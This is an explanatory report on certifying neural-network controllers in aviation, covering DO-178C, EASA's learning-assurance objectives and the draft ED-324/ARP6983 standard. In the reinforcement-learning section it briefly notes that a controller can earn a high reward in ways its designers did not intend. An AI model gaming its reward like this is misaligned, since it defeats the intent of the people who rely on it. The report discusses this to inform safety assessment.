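# How certification requirements for learned controllers are being written in aviation and defense

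## How is flight software certified, and why does a neural network not fit?

Certification is how a public authority decides whether an aircraft design is safe enough to fly. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies designs in the United States and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) does so in Europe, while armed forces approve their own aircraft and weapons. Software has helped fly airliners for decades, and both agencies have settled rules for it. Those rules were developed for programs that people write line by line to carry out a written specification.

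Engineers create some newer software by training it. They collect examples of the right behavior, and a training algorithm adjusts a large set of numbers until the program's output matches the examples closely enough. A learned component is a part of a system, usually a neural network, whose behavior comes from such training. It is a learned controller if its output steers a vehicle or weapon, or directly advises the person who does. *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel, 2022) lists runway-debris detection, vision-based landing, collision avoidance and flight control among the possible uses. Aviation and defense authorities are now working out what evidence to require before such components fly, and in civil aviation they are building on the rules for ordinary flight software.

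### From severity to an allowed failure rate

A company that wants to sell a new airliner applies for a type certificate, the authority's finding that the design meets the airworthiness regulations. The regulations are brief. Section 25.1309 of the US rules, which governs equipment on large airplanes, essentially requires that more severe failures be rarer. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) sets out a means of compliance, a method the regulator accepts for showing that a design meets a legal requirement. The applicant may propose a different one.

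The analysis starts with the airplane's functions, such as braking or showing the pilots their airspeed, rather than its parts. Engineers work out what would happen if each function stopped or went wrong, then sort these failure conditions into five classes. The mildest class has no effect on safety. A minor failure condition slightly increases the crew's workload. A major one cuts safety margins significantly, and a hazardous one cuts them by a large amount or seriously injures or kills a few people other than the flight crew. A catastrophic one kills two or more people, usually with the loss of the airplane. The FAA allows an average probability per flight hour on the order of 10⁻⁵ or less for a major failure condition, 10⁻⁷ for a hazardous one and 10⁻⁹ for a catastrophic one.

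That last figure means one event in a billion flight hours. The International Federation of Airworthiness explains that it comes from an overall goal of less than one accident in 10 million hours from all systems together, or 10⁻⁷ per hour. If a large aircraft has about 100 failure conditions that could cause a fatal accident, each is allowed a hundredth of that rate. If 1,000 airplanes of one type each flew 3,000 hours a year for 30 years, they would log 90 million hours, and the chance of a given catastrophic failure occurring even once would be about 9 percent.

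For hardware, engineers reach such numbers by multiplying failure probabilities. Manufacturers can measure how often parts break, and independent failures rarely coincide. In an FAA example, a component fails once in a million hours, but this causes a catastrophe only if another component has already failed unnoticed. If the chance of that hidden failure is one in a thousand, the probability of a catastrophe is 10⁻⁹ per hour. The rule also requires that no single failure be able to cause a catastrophe, and the FAA generally considers a calculation insufficient without engineering judgment to support it.

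### Why software gets a level and not a rate

Software does not wear out. A mistake in a program is there from the first flight and produces the same wrong output whenever the triggering inputs arrive. A second computer running the same code on the same inputs makes the same error at the same time, so it does not protect against the mistake. Testers cannot find every mistake either. The FAA notes that a complex system may have too many possible states to test, or even to determine. The agency therefore accepts development assurance in place of exhaustive testing. Development assurance consists of planned activities and evidence that justify confidence that developers have found and corrected the errors in requirements, design and code. The more severe the possible failure, the more rigorous this work must be.

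The grade of rigor is called the design assurance level (DAL), or software level. Level A applies to software whose failure could cause a catastrophic failure condition, Level B a hazardous one, Level C a major one and Level D a minor one. Level E applies to software with no effect on safety. Limits on failure rates apply to a function as a whole. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) cites a limit of 10⁻⁹ per hour for a safety-critical function such as flight control. Some published tables print failure rates beside the software levels, which makes the levels easy to misread. A developer who meets every Level A objective has not shown that the code fails less than once in a billion hours, and safety analysts do not enter such a number for it in their calculations.

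### DO-178C, step by step

DO-178C, *Software Considerations in Airborne Systems and Equipment Certification*, explains what each level means in practice. It was written jointly by two standards bodies, RTCA in the United States and EUROCAE in Europe, where it is numbered ED-12C. In *Explicate ’78*, a NASA study for the FAA, Holloway and Graydon (2018) trace today's levels to a complete rewrite of the standard in 1992 and describe the 2011 edition as only an update of that rewrite. The FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) does not require applicants to use DO-178C, but those who do must satisfy every objective for the assigned level. EASA's counterpart, *AMC 20-115D* (2017), allows another method if EASA approves it and the result is equally safe.

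Rapita Systems, a company in the avionics testing business, gives the number of objectives at each level.

| Worst effect of a failure | Allowed probability per flight hour, for the whole function | Software level | Objectives | Structural coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | 10⁻⁹ | A | 71 | statement, decision and MC/DC |
| Hazardous | 10⁻⁷ | B | 69 | statement and decision |
| Major | 10⁻⁵ | C | 62 | statement |
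| Minor | 10⁻³ | D | 26 | none |
| No safety effect | no limit | E | 0 | none |

Suppose system engineers give the software team a requirement to warn the crew if the airplane is close to the ground with its landing gear up. The team refines this into high-level requirements, which state what the software must do but not how. One might be to sound the warning within one second when the altitude is below 500 feet, the gear is not locked down and the crew has not muted the warning. Low-level requirements are detailed enough for a programmer to write code directly from them. They specify, for example, which variable to read, how often, and what to do if the altimeter sends nothing.

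Traceability links these layers. For each high-level requirement, the team records which low-level requirements refine it, which code implements those, and which tests check the result. The record has to work in both directions, so that a reviewer can start from any line of code and find the requirement behind it, or discover that no requirement calls for it.

Testers then derive their tests from the requirements, not from the code. They try 499 and 501 feet, gear up and gear down, and abnormal inputs such as a missing altitude. A tool records which parts of the code the tests exercise. This step, called structural coverage analysis, is meant to find holes in the tests and the requirements. According to *Functional Requirements-Based Automated Testing for Avionics* (2017), inadequate coverage indicates that requirements are missing or that some behavior is unspecified. For example, a programmer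 might have left in a branch that silences the gear warning during ground maintenance. If no requirement covers that branch, no test reaches it, and the tool shows that it never ran.

Higher levels require more thorough testing. Statement coverage starts at Level C and requires tests to run every statement at least once. Level B adds decision coverage, which requires every decision in the code to come out both true and false. Level A adds modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), which requires tests to show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. The gear warning depends on three conditions (low, gear up, not muted). One test with all three true runs the statement that sounds the alarm, and a second test with the decision false completes decision coverage. MC/DC takes four tests out of the eight possible combinations: one with all three conditions true, and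 three with a different condition false each time.

Independence means that someone other than the author does the checking. In Holloway and Graydon's breakdown, Level B adds this requirement to a dozen objectives that already apply at Level C, including the check that source code complies with its low-level requirements. At every level, developers must also keep the software under configuration control, which means they identify the approved version exactly and do not change it without review.

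The steps between levels are uneven. Level D requires high-level requirements and a finished program that meets them, but has no objectives for low-level requirements or source code. Level C adds 36 objectives, mostly about low-level requirements and source code. Level B adds seven more: three on compatibility with the computer that will run the program, three on whether the requirements, design and code are verifiable, and one on decision coverage. Level A adds two, MC/DC and a check on any machine code that does not trace back to the source, and requires stricter independence.

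Nothing in this chain measures how often the program fails. The argument for trusting the result is indirect, and the text of DO-178C leaves much of it unstated. Holloway and Graydon rewrote the document as an explicit argument and found few reasons in it why a given set of objectives should be enough. They also found that the argument depends on a separate safety process and on sound system requirements, since DO-178C itself addresses whether code does what the requirements specify. The best evidence for the process is its record, as Levy and Perl report no commercial aircraft crash that investigators have attributed to a failure of software certified this way. That record excludes crashes in which the code correctly implemented a bad requirement, such as the Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, in which flight-control software repeatedly pushed the nose down on false readings from a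 single sensor, as its design allowed.

### The supplements

DO-178C came out with four companion documents, including DO-330, which covers software tools. When a tool takes over a step that people would otherwise do, and nobody checks its output, the applicant must show that the tool is trustworthy. Examples include programs that generate code from a diagram and programs that measure coverage. A tool that could insert an error into the flight software needs more scrutiny than one that could only fail to notice an error.

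The other three documents adapt the core text to particular techniques, and the FAA does not accept them on their own. DO-331 covers model-based development, in which engineers draw a design as an executable diagram and derive the code from it. The "model" here is that diagram, not a trained network. Simulating it can replace some reviews if the applicant justifies each substitution in detail. DO-332 covers object-oriented code, where the routine that a call runs may depend on the type of object the program is handling at that moment. DO-333 covers formal methods, which let a mathematical proof replace some reviews and tests.

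The committee wrote none of these for machine learning. It finished in November 2011, before neural networks came into wide use.

### A small network with full coverage

Consider a network that estimates the vertical gap between two aircraft from their altitudes *a* and *b*, in thousands of feet. The right answer is the difference between the two, ignoring the sign. The network has three neurons in its middle layer. Each one multiplies the inputs by its weights, adds a constant, and passes on the result if it is positive or zero if it is not. Engineers call a neuron of this kind a rectified linear unit, or ReLU. With the following weights the answer is always exact:

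- h₁ = max(0, a − b)
- h₂ = max(0, b − a)
- h₃ = max(0, a + b − 10)
- gap = 1 · h₁ + 1 · h₂ + 0 · h₃

A programmer would code this as loops of multiply-and-add, with the weights in a separate table:

```
for each neuron i:
    s = constant[i]
    for each input j:
        s = s + weight[i][j] * input[j]
    if s > 0:  h[i] = s
    else:      h[i] = 0
gap = 0
for each neuron i:
    gap = gap + out[i] * h[i]
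```

When the code runs once with the two aircraft at 2,000 and 1,000 feet, neuron h₁ outputs 1. The other two neurons compute −1 and −7, so both output zero. The resulting gap is 1, which is correct. During this run, every statement executes, the "if" is true at least once and false at least once, and each loop both continues and ends. Because each decision in the code has only one condition, this single input achieves statement coverage, decision coverage and MC/DC, which is all the coverage Level A requires.

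Changing one number in the table, the output weight of h₃, from 0 to −5 leaves the code the same. The test still passes, and coverage is still 100 percent. But when the aircraft are at 8,000 and 7,000 feet, h₃ equals 5, and the network outputs a gap of −24,000 feet.

In a handwritten program, the same fault would be an extra clause that subtracts five times the excess whenever *a* + *b* exceeds 10. The test at 2,000 and 1,000 feet would never enter that clause, so the coverage tool would flag it and a reviewer would ask where it came from. In the network, the fault is in the data, and the same few lines of code process all the data. Even a network with a million weights can run through the same loops. Some weights and inputs leave every neuron positive, so a second test is needed to reach the "else" line. Dmitriev and colleagues cite an experiment in which one random input achieved full code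 coverage of a neural network.

Researchers have looked for coverage measures that suit neural networks better than counting lines of code. *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (Usman, Sun and colleagues, 2022) reviews six. The simplest, neuron coverage, records whether each neuron became active at least once during testing, and another adapts MC/DC from conditions to neurons. Neuron coverage would have helped in the example, because h₃ stays at zero throughout the only test. It probably helps less as networks grow, since behavior then depends on which neurons are active together. The 300-neuron networks often studied for the collision-avoidance system ACAS Xu allow up to 2³⁰⁰ on-off patterns, or about 10⁹⁰. Gaps in neuron coverage are also harder to interpret, because a line of code that never runs during testing points to a missing requirement or a stray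 function, while an idle neuron was never assigned a job and so points to nothing in particular.

### Traceability, and a way in at Level D

A neural network's more fundamental conflict with DO-178C is its lack of traceability. Dmitriev and colleagues examined how the standard would apply to a network that stops learning before it flies, and concluded that the traceability objectives cannot be met. Training sets all the weights together, so a person cannot say which requirement a given weight serves. The same problem blocks most design reviews, because reviewers cannot judge the accuracy or consistency of something they cannot read. Classing the weights as configuration data, which DO-178C allows for, does not help, because the applicant would then have to verify all the behavior the data produce. Dmitriev and colleagues consider that impossible for a large network.

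The paper describes a route to certification at Level D. The network is trained before software development begins, and the finished design serves as the low-level requirements. Programmers translate its arithmetic into code and test the program against ordinary written requirements. Level D has no objectives for low-level requirements or structural coverage, so the standard sets none for the part of the system that people can't read. This seems to be a correct reading of the standard, but meeting Level D this way shows little about the network itself. The route does not extend to Level C, where the objectives for low-level requirements apply and the paper finds no conventional way to meet them.

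### The 2021 statement of concerns

By then the industry had already reviewed its standards as a whole. SAE International, an engineering standards body, and EUROCAE had set up a joint committee on machine learning, which published its findings in the spring of 2021 as twin reports. They are SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021), with the number AIR6988, and EUROCAE's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Safety-Related Systems Statement of concerns* (2021), with the number ER-022. The committee compared the standards for aircraft systems, software and electronic hardware with the way that developers typically build a learned component. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, who work for two helicopter makers and an avionics supplier, summarize the gaps it found:

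- Existing standards make no provision for specifications that consist of data, or for the uncertainty that comes with statistical methods.
- When behavior comes from data, developers cannot capture requirements, trace them or write down an explicit design in the usual way.
- Training data may be incomplete, incorrect or unrepresentative, and the resulting component may then behave in ways that nobody intended.
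- Conventional verification is worse at predicting and detecting such unintended behavior than it is with ordinary software.
- Designers and users may be unable to interpret or justify what the component does.
- The systems around a learned component are deterministic, and their designers have to allow for its statistical uncertainty in safety analysis, monitoring and the recording of behavior.

Bezzecchi and colleagues also mention a more practical difficulty. Developers train a network on powerful computers and then convert it to run on the less powerful ones aboard an aircraft, and the two versions can differ subtly.

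Some of these problems are easier to solve than others. Engineers can write new objectives for data, much as they once did for code, by specifying what a dataset must contain and who checks the labels. They can also compare the converted network with the original. Unintended behavior is harder to address because the main defenses against it were traceability, which does not work for a trained network, and structural coverage, which a trained network satisfies trivially. Dmitriev and colleagues add that the committee discussed possible remedies without going into the standards' individual objectives. That work was left to the committee's next project, the draft standard ED-324/ARP6983, and to EASA, which wrote its own guidance without waiting for the draft.

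## What does EASA ask of a developer who trains a neural network?

EASA's most detailed answer is its Concept Paper on machine learning, whose second issue appeared in 2024. It is guidance, not law, but EASA is basing its rulemaking on it, including a 2025 proposal, NPA 2025-07. The Concept Paper consists mainly of numbered objectives for the applicant, and for many of them EASA suggests what evidence would be enough.

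EASA's central idea is learning assurance, which extends development assurance to the data, the training and the trained model. Under EASA's definition, the developer must show that the component meets its requirements at a stated level of performance. The component must also generalize (perform adequately on inputs it has never seen) and be robust (cope with adverse conditions).

EASA worked out much of this with Daedalean, which EASA describes as a Zurich-based start-up working on autonomous flight. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024) describes the two organizations' joint projects. The first, which ended in March 2020, used a visual landing system as its example and produced the development process that EASA now uses. The second, which ended in May 2021, used a network that spots other aircraft and dealt with moving a trained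 network onto flight hardware. Daedalean also used the landing system in a research project with the FAA that included flight tests. The Concept Paper works through the objectives for the landing system, drawing on the FAA project and the first CoDANN report.

The system helps pilots of small aircraft land on hard-surface runways, by day and in good visibility. A camera in the nose takes pictures, and conventional software prepares them for a neural network, which locates the runway and its corners. Conventional software then calculates the aircraft's position from the corners and smooths the result over successive images. A display shows the pilot how far the aircraft is from the planned glide path, much as with a radio-based instrument landing system.

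### How much the system decides

The applicant first classifies the system by how much authority the human keeps. EASA has three levels, each with two parts.

| Level | What the system does | Authority of the human | Example in the Concept Paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1A, augmentation | gathers or analyzes information | full | landing guidance on a display |
| 1B, assistance | supports a choice between options | full | suggesting a radio frequency heard in a controller's message |
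| 2A, cooperation | acts automatically, and decides under the human's direction | full | taxiing along a route that the crew has confirmed |
| 2B, collaboration | decides and acts under supervision, and can reshuffle tasks with the human | partial | a virtual co-pilot |
| 3A, safeguarded automation | decides and acts, while the human can override it after an alert | limited | a fleet of drones with one operator, who can end a flight |
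| 3B, non-supervised automation | decides and acts alone | not applicable | none |

Issue 2 covers Levels 1 and 2. A system's level reflects the most it can do, and an applicant in doubt between two levels must assume the higher one. The landing system is Level 1A because it only displays information. If engineers connected the same network, unchanged, to an autopilot, the system would move to Level 2 or higher.

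EASA uses the design assurance levels from ordinary software, not these levels, to account for how bad a failure would be. For now, a network trained on labeled examples can go no higher than Level C, because experience is limited and the methods for some demanding objectives do not exist yet. A network trained on unlabeled data can go no higher than Level D. In conventional systems, engineers can sometimes give a part a lower level if the surrounding design protects against its failure, but EASA does not allow this inside a learned component.

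The ceiling seems to exclude EASA's own example. The agency assumes that the landing system can contribute to hazardous failure conditions, which would ordinarily call for Level B. An applicant would apparently have to reduce the worst failure condition to major, perhaps by restricting when pilots may rely on the guidance. An advisory system like this one can be risky because a pilot who follows wrong guidance close to the ground has little time to recover.

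### The four building blocks

EASA groups its objectives into four building blocks. The first, the trustworthiness analysis, applies in full to every system. In it, the applicant describes who will use the system and how, classifies the system, and assesses its safety, information security and ethics.

In the safety assessment, a learned component gets an assurance level, as ordinary software does, but the applicant also measures its performance. The applicant chooses the metrics, measures them on test data and feeds the results back into the assessment. For runway detection, EASA suggests precision (the share of reported runways that are real) and recall (the share of real runways that the network reports). The network also draws a box around the runway, and the Jaccard distance measures how well it matches the true box, from zero for a perfect match to one for no overlap. The goal is for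 the new system to be no riskier than an equivalent conventional one.

Some of the ethics objectives are hard to take literally. One requires the applicant to ensure that the system bears "no risk of creating over-reliance", yet EASA acknowledges in its notes on the radio-frequency assistant that such a risk exists. An assessor would probably treat the objective as a duty to reduce the risk.

The second block, AI assurance, covers learning assurance, explanations for engineers and accident investigators, and the recording of data in flight. The third block, human factors, covers what the pilot sees and how the pilot and system share tasks and handle errors. On the landing system's prototype display, an enlarged picture of the runway shows the corners the network has found. If the corners are in the right place, the guidance should be accurate, so the pilot can check the network at a glance.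 This works because the pilot can recognize a runway corner, but many networks have no intermediate result that is so easy to judge.

The fourth block, safety risk mitigation, deals with the risk that remains when a developer cannot fully meet the objectives for learning assurance and explainability. The usual remedy is a monitor that checks the network's output and switches to a conventional backup. EASA does not accept this as a substitute for a proper safety assessment. For the landing system, EASA considers that the applicant could fully meet all the objectives, so it lists no extra mitigation. That seems generous, since the projects behind the example never wrote out the network's requirements in full, though EASA says its examples are not meant to be complete.

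### Requirements, conditions and data

Engineers often draw conventional development as a V, with requirements becoming more detailed down the left side, code at the bottom, and tests up the right side, each checking the layer opposite. Learning assurance turns the V into a W. Developers train and test a model in the first half of the W, then convert it into the version that runs on the aircraft and test it again in the second. There are 46 objectives for a network trained on labeled data, plus others for configuration control, quality assurance and reuse.

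The developer starts with written requirements, as for any other part, and then defines the operational design domain (ODD), the stated range of conditions in which the component has to work. EASA distinguishes the ODD from the operational domain of the whole system, which is less detailed. For the landing system, the operational domain includes altitude, glide slope, sideways deviation, distance to the runway, time of day and weather. The network's ODD adds the brightness and contrast of the camera image. The range for one parameter may depend on the value of another. The ODD may also be narrower than the operational domain if the network performs well enough in only part of it.

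This restores some of the traceability that neural networks lack. A developer can trace a requirement to a condition in the ODD, then to the images that cover this condition, and finally to each image's source. To make this possible, the developer writes data quality requirements covering origin, accuracy, labeling and protection. Experts then review whether the parameters and ranges are correct and complete.

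For the landing network, several people working independently labeled the images by marking the four corners of the runway. Reviewers checked the labels by hand and with a standard statistical sampling procedure. If the labels contained a consistent mistake, the network would learn it and the test would count it as correct, because the labels define the right answer in both training and testing.

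In one objective, EASA asks the applicant to "distribute the data into three separate data sets". Developers use the training set to adjust the weights, the validation set to choose between candidate models, and the test set to measure the final model. For safety-related uses, EASA wants no data point in the test set to appear in the other two. Daedalean had separate groups prepare the sets and left the test images unlabeled until the test phase. It also took account of the runway and landing each image came from. Successive frames of one approach look nearly the same, so a random split would have tested the network on scenes it had practically seen before.

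The data must also be complete, meaning they cover every part of the ODD. One suggested method divides the range of each parameter into intervals and counts the data points in each cell of the resulting grid. This count would have caught the faulty altitude network described earlier, which achieved full code coverage with a single test. If both altitudes run from zero to 10,000 feet in steps of 1,000, the grid has 100 cells, and 45 of them lie beyond the point where the network starts to fail.

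Images are harder to cover with a grid. The landing network's input is a color picture of 512 by 512 pixels, or 786,432 numbers, which is too many for a useful grid. Developers can use the ODD parameters instead, but even the eight listed above make 100 million cells if each is divided into ten intervals. The parameters also don't capture everything in an image. EASA gives the example of backgrounds, which are too varied to codify.

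EASA separately requires the data to be representative, meaning that it should follow the distribution of conditions the component will meet. This can conflict with completeness. A dataset that covers all conditions evenly contains far more rare lighting than pilots encounter, while a representative one may contain too little to test the component in that lighting. Developers would probably have to weight their results or keep extra test data for rare conditions.

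To find better methods, EASA turned to MLEAP, a research project on approving machine learning that is part of the EU's Horizon Europe program. According to EASA's summary, the project's 2023 interim report describes several. Principal component analysis compresses a dataset into two or three dimensions so that people can look for clusters and empty areas on a plot. Entropy analysis is used to find regions so complex that the dataset probably contains too few examples of them. Another method compares individual samples across datasets to check whether the training and test data are similar. MLEAP's main finding on completeness is that developers have to assess it case by case with several methods, and that most cases take extensive expert work and judgment, which means two competent reviewers could disagree about the same dataset.

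### Training and testing the model

Before training starts, the developer has to record the design choices, including the type of model, the learning algorithm, the function that training minimizes and the acceptable limits for the metrics. EASA then asks for training records, such as curves that show how the error fell, and for evidence that training is reproducible, because a result that depends on a lucky starting point or on a few images is weak evidence about the method.

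Daedalean used a convolutional network, a type common in image recognition, and trained it with the open-source library TensorFlow. Such networks can fit complicated patterns, but they may also fit chance patterns in the training data. The company therefore trained the network repeatedly on varied subsets of the data and checked that the resulting models performed similarly. It asked for little credit for the training software, meaning that its safety argument did not depend on that software working correctly. The evidence was to come mostly from tests of the final network.

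EASA then lists several kinds of test for the trained model:

- **Performance:** the developer measures the metrics on the test set. If the results are poor and the developer goes back to change the data or the training, the test set may no longer be valid, and the developer may need a new one.
- **Requirements:** tests check the trained model against each requirement that applies to it. For the landing network, these were limits on the distribution of errors over sequences of images.
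- **Stability:** small changes in the input, such as sensor noise, must not upset the output anywhere in the ODD.
- **Robustness:** one objective asks for "verification of the robustness of the trained model in adverse conditions". The evidence includes tests with snow or fog, with inputs from outside the ODD, and with inputs that someone has designed to fool the network.

In another objective, EASA asks the developer for "quantifiable generalisation bounds", which are mathematical limits on how much worse the network might do in service than in development. For large networks, these bounds are often too loose to be useful.

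The landing example meets these objectives unevenly. Daedalean tested generalization directly by comparing the network's results on runways from the training data with its results on new ones. It also calculated how errors in the corner positions would affect the aircraft's estimated position. The evidence on robustness is weaker. It includes saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most influence the output. These maps can show that a network relies on a nearby building instead of the runway, but they don't show how it behaves in haze.

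EASA's walkthrough gives no error rates and refers to the FAA project's report for details. According to a press release in AVweb (2022), the flight tests showed that the system could identify runways in challenging conditions, both those it had been trained on and those it had not. A video described in Future Transport News' *Land Safely! Daedalean's Visual Landing System* (2021) shows eight landings in Florida in one day, again on both kinds of runway. Such flights are a useful demonstration but are far too few to establish a failure rate.

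### From the trained model to the aircraft

Before a trained model can fly, developers freeze its weights, remove the parts needed only for training, and convert the rest to run on the aircraft's computer. They may also store the weights with less precision or remove some connections so that the model runs faster and uses less memory. Each of these changes can alter the model's output, so EASA asks the applicant to show that the conversion "has not adversely altered the defined model properties", within tolerances set beforehand. The developer can run the same test set on both versions and compare the results, or use mathematical proof. If a change affects the model's behavior, the developer must return to the learning phase.

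EASA expects developers to write the program that executes the network under its existing software guidance, which accepts DO-178C. Developers can learn little about the network's weights from DO-178C's method, but it is still suitable for the code around them.

The requirements for hardware are less settled. Neural networks often run on graphics processors (GPUs), which do many calculations at once. According to EASA, GPUs will need separate guidance because existing hardware guidance does not account for some of their features, such as complex interference between tasks. The 2024 edition of the report by Cima and colleagues has an appendix on the subject. The flight tests of the landing system used uncertified commercial hardware, so they did not test the last part of the W the way a product would have to be tested.

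The developer next repeats the performance, stability and robustness tests on the converted network, then tests it against the requirements in at least two settings, first on the target computer and then within the larger system with its real sensors. Finally, the developer checks the verification itself, a step EASA calls verification of verification. This includes confirming that the test data covered the whole ODD and that the performance tests covered all pairs of its parameters. With eight parameters divided into ten intervals each, there are 28 pairs and 2,800 combinations to cover, which is feasible. But these tests could miss a failure that requires three conditions together, such as low sun, haze and a steep approach.

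### After approval

EASA currently rejects any system that keeps learning in service, so a network must be frozen when EASA approves it. The developer must keep the collected data, the training, validation and test datasets, and the data-processing tools under configuration control, as well as the model.

The system also has to monitor itself. It should check whether its inputs are still within the ODD and estimate its confidence in each output. The landing system disables its guidance when an image looks unlike the training data or uncertainty is high. The applicant can use recorded data to watch for drift, a gradual change in conditions that makes the original test results less relevant.

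If a developer starts from a model that someone else trained, EASA asks for an analysis of how well the model fits the new use and for adequate documentation of how it was made. If the documentation is inadequate, the developer has to meet the corresponding objectives in another way. The developer must also identify functions of the model that the new system does not use and prepare to deactivate them. This is straightforward for software with separate modules, but in a neural network the same weights may serve both used and unused functions.

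### Objectives without agreed methods

The Concept Paper can be criticized for often setting objectives without giving a reliable way to meet them, and EASA largely concedes this. It says that current technology may fall short of some objectives, that formal proofs of robustness seem limited to small regions around particular inputs, and that explaining a network's behavior is still a research problem. EASA replies that the objectives give developers early notice of what it will expect, and that the ceiling at Level C limits the harm if the evidence proves weaker than it looks. It expected further methods to come from MLEAP, industry standards and certification projects.

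EASA's approach is reasonable for low-risk uses, but it sets no pass mark for completeness or robustness. An applicant therefore has to agree with EASA on what is sufficient, and another may get a different answer. Aviation Today (2021) credited the first CoDANN project with establishing that neural networks in safety-critical avionics are technically feasible. The worked example supports only the narrower conclusion that a developer can produce relevant evidence for most of the objectives. It gives little indication of how strong that evidence must be.

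Unintended behavior also remains a problem. EASA replaces traceability and structural coverage with data coverage, tests, explanations and monitoring. These can find faults that appear under conditions someone thought to include in the ODD, but they are less likely to find a fault that depends on something outside the ODD's parameters, such as an unusual pattern of markings beside the runway.

### Reinforcement learning

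Many learned controllers come from reinforcement learning, in which a program practices in a real or simulated environment and receives rewards for good results. Issue 2 does not cover learning assurance for reinforcement learning, although its trustworthiness analysis applies to every type of learning. EASA wrote in the draft that the next release would extend the guidance to both unsupervised and reinforcement learning. The final version added only some objectives for unsupervised learning, and EASA deferred reinforcement learning to a later update.

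EASA's W-shaped process would need substantial changes to cover reinforcement learning. Under the current process, developers collect a dataset, check it against the operational design domain (ODD) and then train on it. In reinforcement learning, the controller's own actions determine which situations it encounters, so the data change as it learns. A reward replaces the labels, and a controller can earn a high reward in ways that its designers did not intend. An assessor would have to examine the reward and the simulator as closely as EASA now examines data.

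A developer might try to get around the exclusion by training a controller with reinforcement learning and then training a second network on labeled examples to imitate it. EASA suggests a similar step for unsupervised learning, where a supervised copy can help meet some objectives, but does not offer this option for reinforcement learning. The second network would have a fixed dataset and could go through the whole W-shaped process. However, its labels would be the first controller's decisions, so the tests would measure how closely it imitates that controller, not whether those decisions were safe.

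## What does the draft industry standard ED-324/ARP6983 add to DO-178C?

ED-324/ARP6983 is a draft standard in which manufacturers and regulators are trying to agree on methods for meeting objectives like EASA's. It comes from the joint committee of SAE International (G-34) and EUROCAE (WG-114) that produced the 2021 statement of concerns. The draft leaves DO-178C unchanged. It adds an earlier process for developing the learned component, followed by a precise description of the trained model that programmers can implement under DO-178C. As of December 5, 2026, the committee has not issued the standard.

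### A layer between system and software

In conventional projects, engineers use ARP4754B to turn an aircraft function into system requirements and assign these to items (individual pieces of software or hardware). They then develop the software under DO-178C and the electronic hardware under DO-254. A slide by Pagetti (2023), a contributor to the draft's section on implementation, places ARP6983 between ARP4754 and these two standards. Engineers would use it to turn system requirements into requirements for individual items, and return to ARP4754 to integrate the finished items. Bezzecchi and colleagues compare this with DO-297, which provides a similar layer for computers shared by several aircraft functions.

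The new layer covers the machine-learning constituent. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to an FAA meeting, defines this as one or more models and the data processing they need to run, treated as a single entity for assurance. A constituent may contain several items, as when a network runs partly on a processor and partly on a separate chip. It may also be just part of one item, such as a small network inside a larger program. Everything outside the constituent stays under the existing standards.

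The draft standard's process follows the same W shape as EASA's. *Certified ML Object Detection for Surveillance Missions* (2024) gives a simplified version. Engineers derive the constituent's operational design domain (ODD) from the system's, build a dataset from it, and design a model. They then write one or more descriptions of the model and implement these on the target hardware.

### From a trained model to C code

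Companies usually train a model in one software framework and run it in another. The first framework exports the model and the second imports it (Gauffriau, De Albuquerque Silva and Pagetti, 2023, *Formal description of ML models for unambiguous implementation*). The computation can change during this transfer, for example if the second framework rounds numbers to suit a special chip.

The draft therefore puts a document called the machine-learning model description between training and implementation. According to *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation* (Valot, Fabre and colleagues, 2025), this document describes the model as a graph whose nodes are operations and whose connections are the data passed between them. It includes the trained weights but leaves out anything that matters only for training, such as the learning rate. It must define each operation unambiguously.

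Valot and colleagues, who work at Airbus Helicopters and the French laboratory ONERA, tried this on two helicopter models. One estimates the aircraft's weight and the other the loads on it. They proceeded as follows:

1. They exported each trained model to ONNX, an open format for exchanging models.
2. They adjusted the ONNX file, because the programs that generate code from it do not support every operation.
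3. They generated C code. Two open-source generators handled the loads model, but neither supported the recurrent layers in the weight estimator, so the team rebuilt that model by hand in SCADE, a design tool for safety-critical software.
4. They compiled the code without optimization, ran it on an embedded processor and compared its outputs with those of the trained model.

By the third step, the developer has ordinary source code that reviewers can check against the description, as DO-178C requires. This fills the gap that Dmitriev and colleagues found at Level C, where a network has no readable low-level requirements. But each weight traces only to the description, and nothing explains its value. If the faulty altitude network from the first section got this far, the description would contain the faulty weight, and code that correctly implemented it would produce the same wrong answers.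 The developer would have to catch the fault earlier, when checking the data and the model.

Valot and colleagues warn that nobody can be sure a converted model is equivalent to the original unless the conversion tool is qualified, its users have long experience with it, or someone reviews its output. Some ONNX definitions also lack critical details, and ONNX does not specify what happens when a result is too large for its number format. A working group is preparing a stricter version for safety-related uses.

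### What counts as a faithful copy

The strictest standard requires the converted model to give bit-for-bit the same output as the trained one. This is difficult because the result of computer arithmetic can depend on the order of operations. In 32-bit floating-point numbers, adding 1 to 100 million gives 100 million, because the format can't store enough digits to record the change. Subtracting 100 million then gives 0, but subtracting it before adding the 1 gives 1.

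Valot and colleagues distinguish four levels of detail in a model description. The lowest contains only the mathematical formulas. The second adds number formats and what happens when a value exceeds their range. The third adds the order of every operation, and the highest adds how the hardware carries out each step and rounds the result. To copy a model exactly, a developer would need all of this detail and would have to reconstruct it for one particular version of the training framework.

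They propose a tolerance instead. Suppose a requirement limits some measure of error to *R*. The developer holds back a reserve *g* and accepts the trained model only if its error is at most *R* − *g*. The programmers must then keep every output within *ε* of the trained model's output, with *ε* small enough that the error cannot grow by more than *g*. For the weight estimator, the average absolute error was 0.053 and the limit 0.07, which leaves 0.017. If no output moves by more than 0.017, the average error cannot rise by more than that. The programmers need only the trained model's outputs, not the right answers.

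The team calculated a tolerance for each of eight measures and applied the tightest, 0.008. This was the tolerance for R², the share of the variation in the true values that the model accounts for. They then compared number formats on 4,288 test samples.

| Number format | Largest difference from the trained model | Within 0.008? |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit floating point, on the embedded processor | 0.0000007 | yes |
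| 16-bit integer | 0.0004 | yes |
| 14-bit integer | 0.002 | yes |
| 16-bit floating point | 0.003 | yes |
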